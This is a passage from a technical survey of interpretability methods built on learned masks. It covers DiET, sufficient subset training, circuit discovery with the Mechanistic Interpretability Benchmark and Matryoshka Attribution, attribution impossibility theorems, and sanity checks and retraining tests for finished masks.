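| Beam search for the best order of removal | 56.4 | 41.1 |
| Hiding one word at a time, signed | 51.6 | 40.2 |
| Integrated gradients, signed | 31.8 | 40.3 |
| Hiding one word at a time, absolute | 16.6 | 28.5 |
| Integrated gradients, absolute | 13.7 | 29.1 |
| Gradient | 12.2 | 28.5 |
| Gradient times input, signed | −3.7 | 19.7 |

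Methods that hide words did best overall, as expected for a model trained to handle hidden words. Beam search also optimises the score directly. Signed measures have an advantage because they can push the model towards the opposite answer. The experiment does not show how much masked fine-tuning improved the explanations, because Madsen and colleagues consider the score invalid for a model that has not had this training.

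Sridhar and colleagues propose MCal, a lighter correction that doesn't change the model's weights. It fits a linear adjustment to the logits, using pairs of predictions on complete and masked inputs. If blacking out parts of a brain scan shifts a classifier towards "healthy", MCal can shift the logits back. This reduced the bias in their experiments, but they warn that it may work less well for some kinds of model. It also cannot recover information that the network lost in an earlier layer.

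### Distractor Erasure Tuning

Random masks often hide features that the model needs. Distractor Erasure Tuning, or DiET, by Bhalla and colleagues, instead trains the model to tolerate the loss of only the unimportant features. It defines the explanation as the smallest binary mask that nearly preserves the output:

minimise Σzᵢ subject to E‖f(x_z) − f(x)‖₁ ≤ ε

Here E is the average over replacements drawn from a chosen distribution Q, and ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute changes in all the class probabilities. If two probabilities change from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.8 and 0.2, the total is 0.2.

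To say what a correct mask would be, Bhalla and colleagues divide each input into a *signal* and a *distractor*. The signal is the smallest set of features that meets two conditions:

- The signal alone gives the same probabilities for the label as the whole input.
- The remaining features, the distractor, reveal nothing about the label.

In photographs of cows and camels, the sky may be a distractor, but sand is part of the signal if the camels usually stand on it.

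They prove that the smallest mask recovers the signal under three conditions. The model must be *Bayes-optimal*, meaning that it outputs the true probability of each label given the input. It must also be robust to Q, meaning that no other distribution of replacements would give smaller masks on average. Finally, the signal must contain no redundancy. Suppose every positive review contains both "great" and "liked", and no negative review contains either. The signal is both words, because leaving one in the distractor would reveal the label. But one word is enough to preserve the output, so the smallest mask misses the other. Photographs contain a lot of this redundancy. For example, either a cow's head or its body is enough to identify it.

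The proof also assumes that the replaced features give the model no information, which can be false, as with the black cat. Suppose the label is the colour of one pixel, black or white, and replaced pixels are set to black. The smallest mask for a black example is then empty, even though that pixel is the signal. A perfect classifier for this task meets the three stated conditions, so the theorem needs another condition.

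Even where the theorem holds, it concerns the information in the data. A real model may ignore part of the signal, and a faithful mask should then leave that part out.

DiET has to find the masks and the robust model together, because each depends on the other. Let f be the original model and g the adapted one, which starts as an exact copy. All the masks start at 1. The method then repeats three steps:

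1. Keep g fixed and shrink each image's mask by minimising Σzᵢ + ‖g(x) − g(x_z)‖₁.
2. Round the masks to 0 and 1, keeping fewer pixels in each round.
3. Keep the masks fixed and train g to minimise ‖g(x) − g(x_z)‖₁ + ‖f(x) − g(x)‖₁.

In the third step, the first term trains g so that hiding the pixels has little effect on its output. The second term keeps g's output on complete images close to f's. This is a form of *distillation*, in which one model learns to reproduce another's outputs. Because the masks and the model adapt to each other, the choice of pixels could come to encode the answer, as in the jointly trained pairs described in an earlier section.

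### Testing DiET on planted signals

Bhalla and colleagues tested DiET on image classifiers whose predictive features they largely knew. One dataset placed a handwritten digit on a coloured background among smaller digits and patches of noise. The other consisted of chest X-rays, with a barely visible patch of noise on every "normal" image. Moving the patch from the normal images to the pneumonia images reduced the original classifier's accuracy from 100% to 0%, which confirmed that it relied on the patch.

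The table shows the overlap between the highest-ranked pixels and the known signal, measured as the number of pixels in both sets divided by the number in either. If the two sets are the same size, an overlap of 0.461 means that about 63% of the selected pixels are correct, and 0.821 means about 90%.

| Method | Digits | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| DiET | 0.461 | 0.821 |
| FullGrad | 0.389 | 0.528 |
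| Grad-CAM | 0.295 | 0.000 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.252 | 0.045 |
| Gradient | 0.117 | 0.017 |

The other four methods all use gradients. Bhalla and colleagues also deliberately trained classifiers whose gradients pointed to the top-left corner of every image. With these classifiers, DiET's overlap stayed at 0.454 on digits and fell to 0.631 on X-rays, while FullGrad's fell to 0.333 on digits and 0.004 on X-rays.

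The researchers tested the adaptation itself by hiding everything outside the known signal. On digits, this changed the output by 0.027 for the DiET model and 0.107 for the original model. The change was 0.167 for a model trained with random masks, so random masking did not help here, although it had helped with text.

For photographs of faces labelled by hair colour, there was no complete ground truth to compare the masks with. Hiding the 80% of pixels that DiET ranked lowest left the adapted model 96.0% accurate. Hiding the 80% it ranked highest reduced accuracy to 33.9%, about what guessing among the three hair colours would give. Pixels outside the masks seem to give the model little evidence, although it was also trained to do without them.

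### Networks that choose their own sufficient sets

A network can also learn to output an explanation along with each prediction. Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, train such networks to return a sufficient set. They distinguish three forms of sufficiency:

- *Baseline*: the class stays the same when one fixed replacement fills the hidden features.
- *Probabilistic*: it stays the same with at least a chosen probability when the hidden features are random.
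- *Robust*: it stays the same for every value the hidden features could take within a set range.

The form can change the answer. The table shows the smallest sufficient set for two simple models whose features are 0 or 1. In both inputs, every feature is 1.

| Model | Baseline of 0 | Probabilistic, at least 95% | Robust, any values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs 1 if its two features are equal | None | Both | Both |
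| Outputs 1 unless all ten features are 0 | One | None | One |

In the second model, random values are all zero with a probability of only 1 in 1,024, so the probabilistic form ignores that case, while the robust form has to account for it.

The method, sufficient subset training, runs the network twice on each training example. The first run returns a prediction and a value between 0 and 1 for every feature. The second run keeps the features with values of at least 0.5 and changes the rest. Training minimises the sum of three terms: the error in the first prediction, the difference between the two predictions, and a penalty on the size of the set of kept features. For robust sufficiency, the method uses an adversarial search for the changes to the other features that alter the prediction most.

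| Data | Changes to hidden features | Input kept | Class preserved | Accuracy change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Worst case, up to 0.12 per pixel | 1.42% | 99.28% | +0.15 |
| Digits | Zero | 23.69% | 96.52% | −1.26 |
| Digits | Random | 0.65% | 99.11% | +0.36 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | Worst case, up to 0.12 | 12.99% | 90.43% | −1.96 |
| ImageNet photographs | Worst case, up to 0.12 | 0.46% | 80.88% | −4.7 |
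| Film reviews | Mask token | 28.96% | 98.05% | −0.89 |
| Film reviews | Random words | 49.7% | 95.67% | −0.87 |

The 0.46% for ImageNet means that, in about 81% of photographs, protecting that small share of the pixels was enough to keep the prediction stable while the other pixels changed slightly. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, a change of 0.12 leaves the rest of the picture clearly visible, so the result does not mean that the network can recognise a photograph from 0.46% of its pixels.

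When random noise replaced the rest of a digit image, about five pixels preserved the class 99% of the time. Five pixels contain little of a digit's shape, so their positions may be encoding the answer, as L2X's single pixels did, and the sufficiency score cannot rule this out.

Once trained, the network explains an ImageNet photograph in about 0.0001 seconds, compared with 266.5 seconds for Meaningful Perturbation. Bassan and colleagues applied the older methods to ordinary classifiers, so their comparisons of mask size and sufficiency are between different models as well as different methods.

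### Spatial attention noise masks

Formby, Wang and Smith's *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability* places a mask network in front of an image classifier and trains the two together. The method replaces the regions hidden by the mask with random noise that has the same mean and spread as the image's pixels. The classifier processes both the complete and the masked image.

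The training objective is the sum of five equally weighted terms. Two are the classification errors on the complete and masked images, and a third brings the classifier's internal summaries of the two images closer together. A smoothness term removes speckle from the mask. The last term compares the distribution of mask values with a target concentrated near 0 and 1, because the model could satisfy a simple size penalty by dimming the whole image.

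| Data | Ordinary classifier | Adapted, complete image | Adapted, masked image |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 75.47% | 73.81% | 67.04% |
| ImageNet photographs | 70.22% | 69.76% | 68.02% |
| Lung CT scans | 71.95% | 71.20% | 71.22% |
| Brain MRI scans | 88.16% | 87.07% | 86.02% |
| Abdominal ultrasound | 95.80% | 95.80% | 95.24% |

The masks are much less selective than the others in this section. On 500 ImageNet photographs, the mask values averaged about 0.5, while the target distribution averages 0.29. On ultrasound scans, masking the black background was largely enough to match the target, so the masks often kept most of the scan itself. When the masks were used to rank parts of the image by their importance to the prediction on the complete image, they had an insertion area of 0.575 and a deletion area of 0.160. Occlusion maps for the same classifier scored 0.572 and 0.187.

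Formby and colleagues suggest comparing the predictions for the masked and complete versions of each image. If the predictions disagree, information outside the mask affected the prediction on the complete image. The researchers regard agreement as strong evidence that the visible regions are sufficient for the decision. These regions are sufficient for the masked prediction, apart from anything the mask's shape reveals about the rest of the image, but the prediction on the complete image may still rest on other evidence.

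"Learning Feature Importance Masks That Are Faithful to a Neural Network" tests robustness by pasting ImageNet objects onto unrelated backgrounds. The ordinary classifier was 57.23% accurate in this test. The adapted one was 57.31% accurate on complete images and 59.97% on masked ones, apparently because the masks removed misleading background that still influenced its predictions on complete images.

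### Same outputs, different reasons

The objection that the model has been changed applies to all these methods, but DiET does the most to address it. On complete images, its adapted models predicted the same class as the originals at least 99.5% of the time. This shows that one model could replace the other on similar images with little effect on the results, but it doesn't show that they use the same features.

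Even if the original and adapted models agree on complete inputs, that is little evidence that the same masks are faithful to both. A mask depends on how a model responds to partly hidden inputs, and the training is meant to change those responses. For example, suppose two features are always equal in the data, and the original model outputs the first while the adapted model outputs the second. The models agree on every real input, but a faithful mask keeps the first feature for the original model and the second for the adapted model.

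Parchami-Araghi, Böhle and colleagues (2024) observed a similar failure in distillation in *Good Teachers Explain*. Their original model had learned to classify birds by the bird rather than the background. The training photographs showed waterbirds over water and landbirds over land, so a new model could match the original's outputs by using the background. When the backgrounds were swapped in this two-class task, four types of distilled model agreed with the original on only 55.5% to 59.0% of photographs. Training them to match the original's explanations as well raised agreement to between 64.4% and 68.7%.

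DiET has an advantage here because the adapted model keeps the original's architecture and starts from its weights. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) made 93,510 comparisons, across 24 datasets, between the attributions of models that gave the same prediction. In 35.4% of them, the rank correlation was below 0.5. Most of the disagreement was between different kinds of model, such as decision trees and linear models, and models of the same kind agreed much more closely.

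But a shared architecture does not guarantee that two models will have similar attributions. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) compared similarly accurate models that predicted the same class for the same input. Those that differed in their random initialisation often had markedly different attributions. Starting from the original weights should reduce this variation, but further training can still make the model rely on other features.

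Coarse explanations can also hide a change in the model. Czufarow and Babin (2026), in *Transferring Visual Explanations*, distilled a large image classifier into a smaller one with five different training settings. In two of the five, the smaller model's coarse heatmaps fell on the labelled object slightly more than before distillation. In all five, its fine-grained maps placed a smaller share of their total on the object, and the smallest loss was about 8%. Overlap with an object measures plausibility rather than faithfulness, but the result shows that two models' explanations can look alike at one level of detail and differ at another.

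The X-ray experiment is better evidence for DiET, because Bhalla and colleagues knew what the original classifier relied on and the adapted model's masks highlighted it. But that classifier had one dominant cue, while ordinary photographs offer many. A more general check is to make realistic changes to complete inputs, such as swapping backgrounds, and compare the two models' responses. If the original model's prediction changes and the adapted model's does not, the adapted model's masks are a poor guide to the original.

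### Deploying the adapted model

The objection no longer applies if the adapted model replaces the original, since the masks then concern the model that makes the decisions. Madsen and colleagues require researchers to test explanations on the same model that people use. They therefore reject methods that retrain a separate model only for evaluation.

Replacing the model is easiest when the adaptation reduces accuracy only slightly, as with masked fine-tuning. A loss of 4.7 points on ImageNet is harder to accept. The owner also needs access to the model's weights and suitable data. DiET normally uses the whole training set, but a version tuned on 1,500 unlabelled digit images did almost as well in most tests as one tuned on 8,835. With 95% of the pixels hidden, the version tuned on fewer images was 93.7% accurate and the other was 96.6% accurate.

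Deploying the adapted model does not remove the risk that a jointly trained mask encodes the answer. It also does not explain decisions already made with the old model. If a lender used the old model to reject an applicant, it owes the applicant the reasons for that model's decision, and the new model might have rejected the same application for different reasons.

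## Learning masks for text and for the inside of language models

Most of the methods described so far explain image classifiers, where the features are pixels that can fade gradually and the output is a single label. In a language model, the features are words and the output may be a long answer. The model's internal components are easier to mask than words, and much of the recent work on learned masks concerns them.

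### What changes when the features are words

Words cannot be partly hidden the way pixels can, and removing whole words causes problems. Deleting "was" from "The film was not good" leaves an ungrammatical sentence, while deleting "not" leaves a grammatical one with the opposite meaning, so the deletion adds new evidence as well as removing some. Deleting a word also moves every later word one position earlier, which changes the part of the input that the mask was meant to keep.

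Replacing a masked word with a placeholder keeps the other words in position, and models such as BERT were pretrained with one. Models that generate text usually have no placeholder, so masked text differs from their training data unless someone adapts the model to it, for example by masked fine-tuning.

Anyone explaining a generated answer also has to choose which output to explain. The model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. For example, if a model answers "Who wrote Hamlet?" with two tokens, "William" and "Shakespeare", the input for "Shakespeare" includes "William".

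| Question | Probability of "William" | Probability of "Shakespeare" after "William" | Probability of the whole answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| "Hamlet" hidden | 0.02 | 0.70 | 0.014 |

A mask for the second token alone can leave out "Hamlet" without lowering that token's probability much, because the "William" the model has already generated makes the surname likely. A mask for the whole answer has to keep "Hamlet", but the probability of the whole answer depends on its exact wording. If a masked question led the model to answer "Shakespeare wrote it", the original wording would get a low probability even though the answer was the same.

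### DiffMask

*How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* (De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues, 2020) introduced DiffMask, an early mask network for text. A small network uses the hidden layers of the explained model to select which input tokens to keep. During training, the mask values are random and can be exactly 0. A value of 0 blocks all information from that token. Gradients can still pass through the mask, so training doesn't need the noisier score-function estimator.

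The small network can work from early or late layers, so DiffMask also gives some idea of when a word becomes dispensable. In one example, a 24-layer model answered a question about a text that mentioned "Santa Clara Marriott", and DiffMask needed 13 to 16 layers before it discarded the phrase. De Cao and colleagues take this as the point at which the model itself identifies the phrase as irrelevant. The result more directly shows that a separate network can detect the phrase's irrelevance from those layers. The model may use that information later or not at all.

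### Training a mask together with its complement

In *LLM Explainability via Attributive Masking Learning*, Barkan, Toib and colleagues (2024) train a mask network to hide as much text as possible while keeping the prediction close to the original. They simultaneously train it so that the inverse mask, which shows only the text the first mask hid, changes the prediction substantially.

This is the same hybrid of preservation and deletion that keeps both "great" and "liked" when either word is enough for the prediction.

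Barkan and colleagues report that the method outperformed various leading explanation methods on several benchmarks. They tested it on encoder models, which process a whole text at once, and on decoder models, which generate text token by token. The method can also optimise the same metric later used to evaluate the explanation, which makes a high score on it weaker evidence of faithfulness.

*A Learning-based Approach for Explaining Language Models*, from the same group, describes Learning Attributions, a method with only a deletion objective. It trains a network to hide the least information that substantially changes the output. Like any deletion mask, the result can leave out one of two words that the model needs together.

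### Replacing components with values from a contrasting input

Each layer of a typical language model contains *attention heads*, which move information between tokens, and an *MLP block*, whose neurons process each token separately. A mask can select heads, blocks, neurons or the connections between components. Researchers call the selected part of the network a *circuit*.

A hidden component needs a replacement value, which usually comes from running the model on a contrasting input. For example, a model should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". Changing the second "John" to "Mary" makes "John" the right answer. The program runs the model on the changed sentence and records every component's value. It then runs the model on the original sentence, replacing the hidden components' values with the recorded ones.

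*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) uses these replacements because they are values that the components actually produce, unlike zeros or random noise. However, a combination of values from two sentences may still be unusual.

The contrast also determines which components the mask can reveal. Both sentences about the apple call for a name, so a component that detects the need for a name has nearly the same value in each. Hiding it changes little, so the mask will probably leave it out. The mask might include it if the contrast were a sentence that calls for a verb.

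These masks also tend to explain a task rather than a single prediction. The optimiser learns one mask from many sentence pairs, so a component that matters for only a few pairs may rank low.

### Edge Pruning

Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, learned masks over connections. They drew mask values from the hard concrete distribution and trained the mask to keep the output probabilities close to the full model's, with a penalty on the difference between the mask's size and a target.

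The method worked on CodeLlama-13B, a model with 13 billion parameters, but needed 32 high-end GPUs. Circuits in large models could still contain hundreds of connections, which made them hard to interpret. Bhaskar and colleagues also warned that a circuit can reproduce the full model's outputs perfectly yet misrepresent how the model computes them.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

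Mueller and colleagues built their benchmark to compare circuit-finding methods under the same conditions. It has four kinds of task: completing sentences like the one about Mary and John, simple arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about colours, and school science questions. The models range from GPT-2 Small to Llama-3.1 8B. Every example has a fixed contrasting input, and a private test set determines the leaderboard scores.

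For a circuit C, let m(C) be the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the contrasting input's answer. The benchmark defines faithfulness as

(m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where N is the full network and ∅ is the network with every component replaced. A value of 0 means that the circuit recovers none of the difference between them, and 1 means that it matches the full network.

Suppose three components a, b and c add 3, 2 and −1 to m on the original input, and −3, −2 and 1 when their values come from the contrasting input.

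| Components kept | m | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| None | −4 | 0 |
| a | 2 | 0.75 |
| a and b | 6 | 1.25 |
| All three | 4 | 1 |

Leaving out c gives a value above 1, because c lowers the score of the right answer. The benchmark therefore has two scores. The *circuit performance ratio* (CPR) is the area under the faithfulness curve as the circuit grows, and higher is better. The *circuit-model distance* (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, so it penalises 1.25 as much as 0.75. Mueller and colleagues recommend CPR for finding components that promote a behaviour and CMD for explaining the model's whole algorithm.

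### Matryoshka Attribution step by step

Arora and colleagues designed Matryoshka Attribution to learn one ranking that works for circuits of every size. For n components, it works as follows:

1. Give every component an importance score of 0.
2. Draw an original and a contrasting input, and a random budget k between 1 and n − 1.
3. Turn the importance scores into mask values that add up to k, using the sigmoid top-k formula.
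4. Run the contrasting input and record each component's value h.
5. Run the original input. A component with mask value z passes on z times its newly computed value plus (1 − z) times h. The new value already reflects any mixing in earlier layers.
6. Adjust the importance scores by gradient descent to increase m.
7. Repeat from step 2, for 500 steps with whole components or 5,000 with connections.

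The benchmark then tests the ranking with binary masks. The version that ranks connections came first on the leaderboard, with an average CPR of 5.6 compared with 1.95 for the runner-up.

Matryoshka Attribution also needs less computation than older mask-learning methods, which train a separate mask for each size. Training eight or nine masks for 3,000 steps each takes roughly fifty times as many steps as it takes for whole components, yet the separately trained masks had an average CPR 0.21 lower.

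### The link to integrated gradients

At the first step, all the importance scores are 0, so every component has the same mask value, t = k/n. The components take their values from the contrasting input at t = 0 and from the original at t = 1. Drawing k at random therefore picks a random point on a path between the two inputs, and integrated gradients averages gradients along this kind of path.

Arora and colleagues prove that after one step of ordinary gradient descent, the expected scores are proportional to a version of integrated gradients, up to a small error. This version subtracts the average over all components and weights each point on the path by 6t(1 − t), which is 1.5 in the middle of the path and 0.54 at t = 0.1.

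Later steps differ from integrated gradients. Once the scores differ, the mask mostly keeps the highest-ranked components, and the gradient measures what another component would add to them. If two components have the same function, the second may add little once the first is kept. Integrated gradients cannot adapt to this because it averages gradients along a path where all components have the same mask value.

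In a test on whole components, Matryoshka Attribution had an average CPR of 2.06. A version without learning scored 1.33, close to integrated gradients at 1.30.

### What the benchmark score rewards

A circuit that behaved exactly like the full model would have a faithfulness of 1, so a CPR of 5.6 means that the circuits often exaggerated the model's preference for the right answer. Arora and colleagues identify two flaws in CPR as a measure of good circuits:

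- Faithfulness has no upper limit, so very high values at some sizes can make up for low values at others.
- The score mostly reflects large circuits. Those with at most 1% of the components account for less than 1% of the range, and even a random ranking scores about 0.25.

For example, suppose a ranking has a faithfulness of 0 at every tested size up to 10%, 12 at sizes of 20% and 50%, and 1 for the full model. Its CPR is 7.45, whereas a ranking that matches the full model at every size scores about 1.

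They therefore introduced *compactness*. For each circuit size, they measure how often the original answer still has a higher logit than the contrasting one. They then average over sizes on a logarithmic scale, so sizes from 0.1% to 1% count as much as those from 10% to 100%. The maximum score is 1, and exaggerating a correct preference does not raise it. However, changes too small to switch the preferred answer do not affect the score either.

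The neuron results in the table are averages over eight grammar and arithmetic tasks on a Llama model, and the other results are averages over the benchmark's 12 combinations of task and model. The results in the pruning row come from Edge Pruning for connections and from versions of it for the other two columns.

| Method | Whole components: CPR / compactness | Connections: CPR / compactness | Neurons: CPR / compactness |
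|---|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka Attribution | 2.06 / 0.48 | 6.59 / 0.83 | 6.22 / 0.56 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.30 / 0.47 | 1.61 / 0.94 | 1.47 / 0.60 |
| Pruning | 1.35 / 0.36 | 2.53 / 0.56 | 2.85 / 0.19 |

Matryoshka Attribution has by far the highest CPR, but integrated gradients matches or beats it on compactness. If Matryoshka Attribution draws small budgets more often, its compactness rises to 0.92 for connections and 0.62 for neurons, but its CPR falls to 6.29 and 3.90.

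The training objective explains much of the lead on CPR. On ten tasks with whole components, training to increase m gave a CPR of 1.67. When Arora and colleagues instead trained the method to match the full model's output probabilities, CPR fell to 0.98 and compactness stayed at 0.52. That CPR is close to what this objective aims for, since a perfect match would score about 1. Integrated gradients had a CPR of 1.17 and a compactness of 0.50 on the same tasks. The leaderboard result was for connections, which this experiment did not test.

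A method can also have a high CPR without finding the neurons known to matter. Earlier intervention experiments had identified neurons in one layer of Llama that help compute the answers to four arithmetic tasks. Matryoshka Attribution ranked these neurons highly and did at least as well as integrated gradients. Older mask-learning methods found them no more often than chance, yet one of those methods had about three times the CPR of integrated gradients on the same tasks. Matryoshka Attribution also did no better than chance when a small constant in its optimiser was left at its default value, so its success depends on careful tuning.

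### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a limit on what some attributions can reveal about a model. The theorem covers methods with two properties:

- *Completeness*: the attributions add up to the model's output minus its average output on a set of reference inputs.
- *Linearity*: if the model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function.

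Integrated gradients has both properties, as does SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values.

A model with one feature shows the problem. Let the reference input be 0 and the actual input 1, and compare two models:

- A(x) = x
- B(x) = 3x up to x = 0.5, and 2 − x after that

Both models output 0 at the reference and 1 at the actual input, so a complete method must give the feature an attribution of 1 in each. But raising the feature slightly above 1 increases A's output and decreases B's. This difference appears in the ordinary gradient, which is 1 for A and −1 for B, but not in the attribution.

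The theorem extends this to any two ways in which the output might respond to small changes in a feature. Suppose a user looks at the attributions and decides which of the two responses the model has. *Specificity* is the worst-case probability of being right when the first is true, and *sensitivity* is the same for the second. Then

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so the attributions are not guaranteed to do better than guessing. The result requires a class of models rich enough to include simple functions like B, which neural networks can represent. It also requires reference inputs outside the range of small changes being studied.

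This is a worst-case result, but Bilodeau and colleagues also tested trained networks. They used attribution methods to predict whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were about as accurate as guessing. Gradients and two other local methods sometimes did better on simple tabular data, but no method clearly beat guessing on images.

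### Whether a learned ranking escapes the theorem

Arora and colleagues argue that the theorem does not apply to Matryoshka Attribution, partly because the method is neither complete nor linear. Adding the same number to every importance score leaves the masks unchanged, so the total of the scores has no meaning. With only one component, the mask value always equals the budget, so the component's score stays at 0. Linearity would then require every score to be 0 in larger models too.

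This is correct, but it does not make the scores more informative. The theorem covers any decision based on the attributions, including one that first subtracts their average. Subtracting the average breaks completeness but adds no information. With a particular distribution of budgets, the expected scores after the first step of Matryoshka Attribution are essentially integrated gradients with the average subtracted, so only the later steps could avoid the theorem's limits.

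Their second argument is stronger. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task concretely, and Matryoshka Attribution does so by optimising for preserving the answer with only the top k components. But the theorem concerns a different task. Models A and B agree at 0 and 1, so testing a ranking with features fully kept or fully replaced cannot distinguish them. Someone could still be wrong to assume that slightly increasing the activity of a highly ranked component would raise the output.

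The benefit of optimising the stated task also depends on the measure of success. Learning raised CPR from 1.33 to 2.06 for whole components, but compactness only from 0.47 to 0.48. Integrated gradients did about as well as learning at finding small circuits that preserve the answer, even though the theorem applies to it. This is consistent with the theorem, which concerns small changes and the worst case over many possible models.

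The best way to train the method depends on the task. Arora and colleagues also trained it to find components whose replacement switches the model to the contrasting answer. This version did better on measures of switching and worse on the usual measures of preservation.

Bilodeau and colleagues suggest that running the model many times can be more reliable than using a complicated attribution method. A simple way to do this for circuits is to replace each component in turn and record the effect. This method took between 63,000 and 144,000 runs per task and had a compactness of 0.41, compared with 0.48 for Matryoshka Attribution after 500 training steps. It can miss components that matter only in combination. Running the model directly is more practical for checking a few finished circuits.

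A ranking is also limited because it scores each feature separately. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that such scores can fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and proposes scoring groups instead. Matryoshka Attribution tests components together during training but still gives each one a single score. Like Shapley values, these scores do not distinguish components that can substitute for each other from components that work only as a pair.

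## Testing a finished mask

A mask trained to raise a score will usually do well on that score, so a good result is weak evidence that the mask is faithful. *New Definitions and Evaluations for Saliency Methods* (2022) compares image masks learned with and without a smoothness penalty. Both kinds did very well on insertion, even though only the penalty discourages fine patterns that trick the network. Most methods did no better than a random mask on deletion, so that test was little help.

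A useful test has to differ from the training objective, for example in what replaces the hidden features or whether it keeps or removes the selected features.

### High scores without better explanations

Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, raised the scores of text explanations without changing the explanations. Tests of comprehensiveness and sufficiency run the model on the highlighted words alone and on the text without them. These fragments don't look like complete texts, so a second network can learn to recognise them. Hsia and colleagues put this detector in front of the original model and gave the combination three rules:

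1. For a complete text, return the original model's output.
2. For the highlighted words of a class, give that class a probability of 1.
3. For a text without the highlighted words of a class, give that class a probability of 0.

The table shows the results for film reviews, where each explanation contains the top 10% of words. The combined model classified complete reviews as well as the original. Hsia and colleagues reverse the sign of sufficiency so that higher is better, and the sum of sufficiency and comprehensiveness cannot exceed 1. LIME, one of the methods, fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs on altered texts.

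| Explanation | Comprehensiveness, original model | Comprehensiveness, with detector | Sum of both scores, original model | Sum of both scores, with detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.80 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.18 | 0.74 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.37 | 0.82 |
| Random words | 0.01 | 0.65 | −0.05 | 0.77 |

With the detector, random words scored 0.77, while the best real explanation of the original model scored 0.37. Hsia and colleagues also got high scores from EVAL-X, the evaluator trained on random masks, by selecting the words most typical of the predicted class.

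Such a detector and a mask optimiser both exploit the test's dependence on partial inputs that the model never receives in normal use. They differ in that the detector has to be built deliberately, and the optimiser changes the mask rather than the model. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues note in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* that deletion has this problem too. An optimiser can find an order of removal that changes the prediction as much as possible without reflecting how the model behaves.

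### Randomising the model's weights

A sensible first test is whether the mask depends on the model at all. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a network's weights with random numbers, starting at the output layer and working down, and recomputed the explanation at each stage. They also trained networks on shuffled labels and compared the resulting explanations with those from normally trained networks. An explanation that barely changes in these tests cannot describe what the network learned.

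The gradient and Grad-CAM, a coarse heatmap from one of the last layers, changed when the network's weights were randomized. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative signals while computing the gradient, did not change even when every weight was random. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model.

The result can depend on the method used to compare the maps. For integrated gradients, the rank correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as Adebayo and colleagues had randomized the top layers. But when they ignored the signs of the attributions, the maps stayed similar to the original, and the outline of a bird remained visible.

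Applying the test to a learned mask means repeating the search on the randomised network. Two searches on the same network also produce somewhat different masks, so their agreement serves as a reference point. When Trędowicz and colleagues repeated SEAMS with different random seeds, the masks for a small vision transformer's class probability had an average correlation of 0.84 and an overlap of 0.62. The transformer's masks agreed much less with those for ConvNeXt-Tiny, a convolutional network, with a correlation of 0.27 and an overlap of 0.13. This suggests that SEAMS masks depend on the model, although the comparison was between two trained networks, not between a trained network and a randomised version of it.

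The test is harder to interpret for a mask network. If the mask network takes only the image as input, its output stays the same until someone retrains it for the randomised model. *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Map Methods for Model Interpretability* (Phang, Park and Geras, 2020) used a mask network that takes the classifier's internal activations as input, and this network passed the test. But randomising the classifier also scrambles those activations, so the masks would probably change even if they had never explained the classifier well.

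A larger change is not necessarily better. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) showed in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that maps of pure noise get excellent scores, because two noise maps have nothing in common. Guided backpropagation did badly on their randomisation test but clearly beat the gradient when they hid image regions and measured the effect on the output.

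A faithful map should also keep some of its structure when the upper layers are randomized. If the lower layers do not respond to the smooth surface of a lake, the upper layers cannot respond to it either, whether they are trained or random, so the lake should have low importance in both maps. Binder and colleagues conclude that the test is not suitable for ranking methods, but it can still detect a mask that does not change at all.

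### Removing the top features and retraining

The next step is to check whether the selected features matter. Hiding them and running the same model mixes the loss of evidence with the strangeness of the altered input. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", to separate the two. It works as follows:

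1. Rank the pixels of every training and test image with the method under test.
2. Replace a fixed share of the highest-ranked pixels with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images, and compare it with the accuracy after removing random pixels.

ResNet-50 was 76.68% accurate on ordinary ImageNet photographs. Removing a random 90% of the pixels reduced its accuracy to 0.5%, but a network retrained on such images reached 63.53%. Most of the drop without retraining therefore came from unfamiliar inputs rather than lost information.

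Hooker and colleagues also tested ROAR on artificial data with 16 features, of which only four were informative. They removed features according to the worst possible ranking, which put the informative ones last. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, so the ranking looked good. When they retrained the model, accuracy did not fall until the 12 useless features were gone.

On photographs, the gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than a random ranking. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine many noisy gradient maps, did much better.

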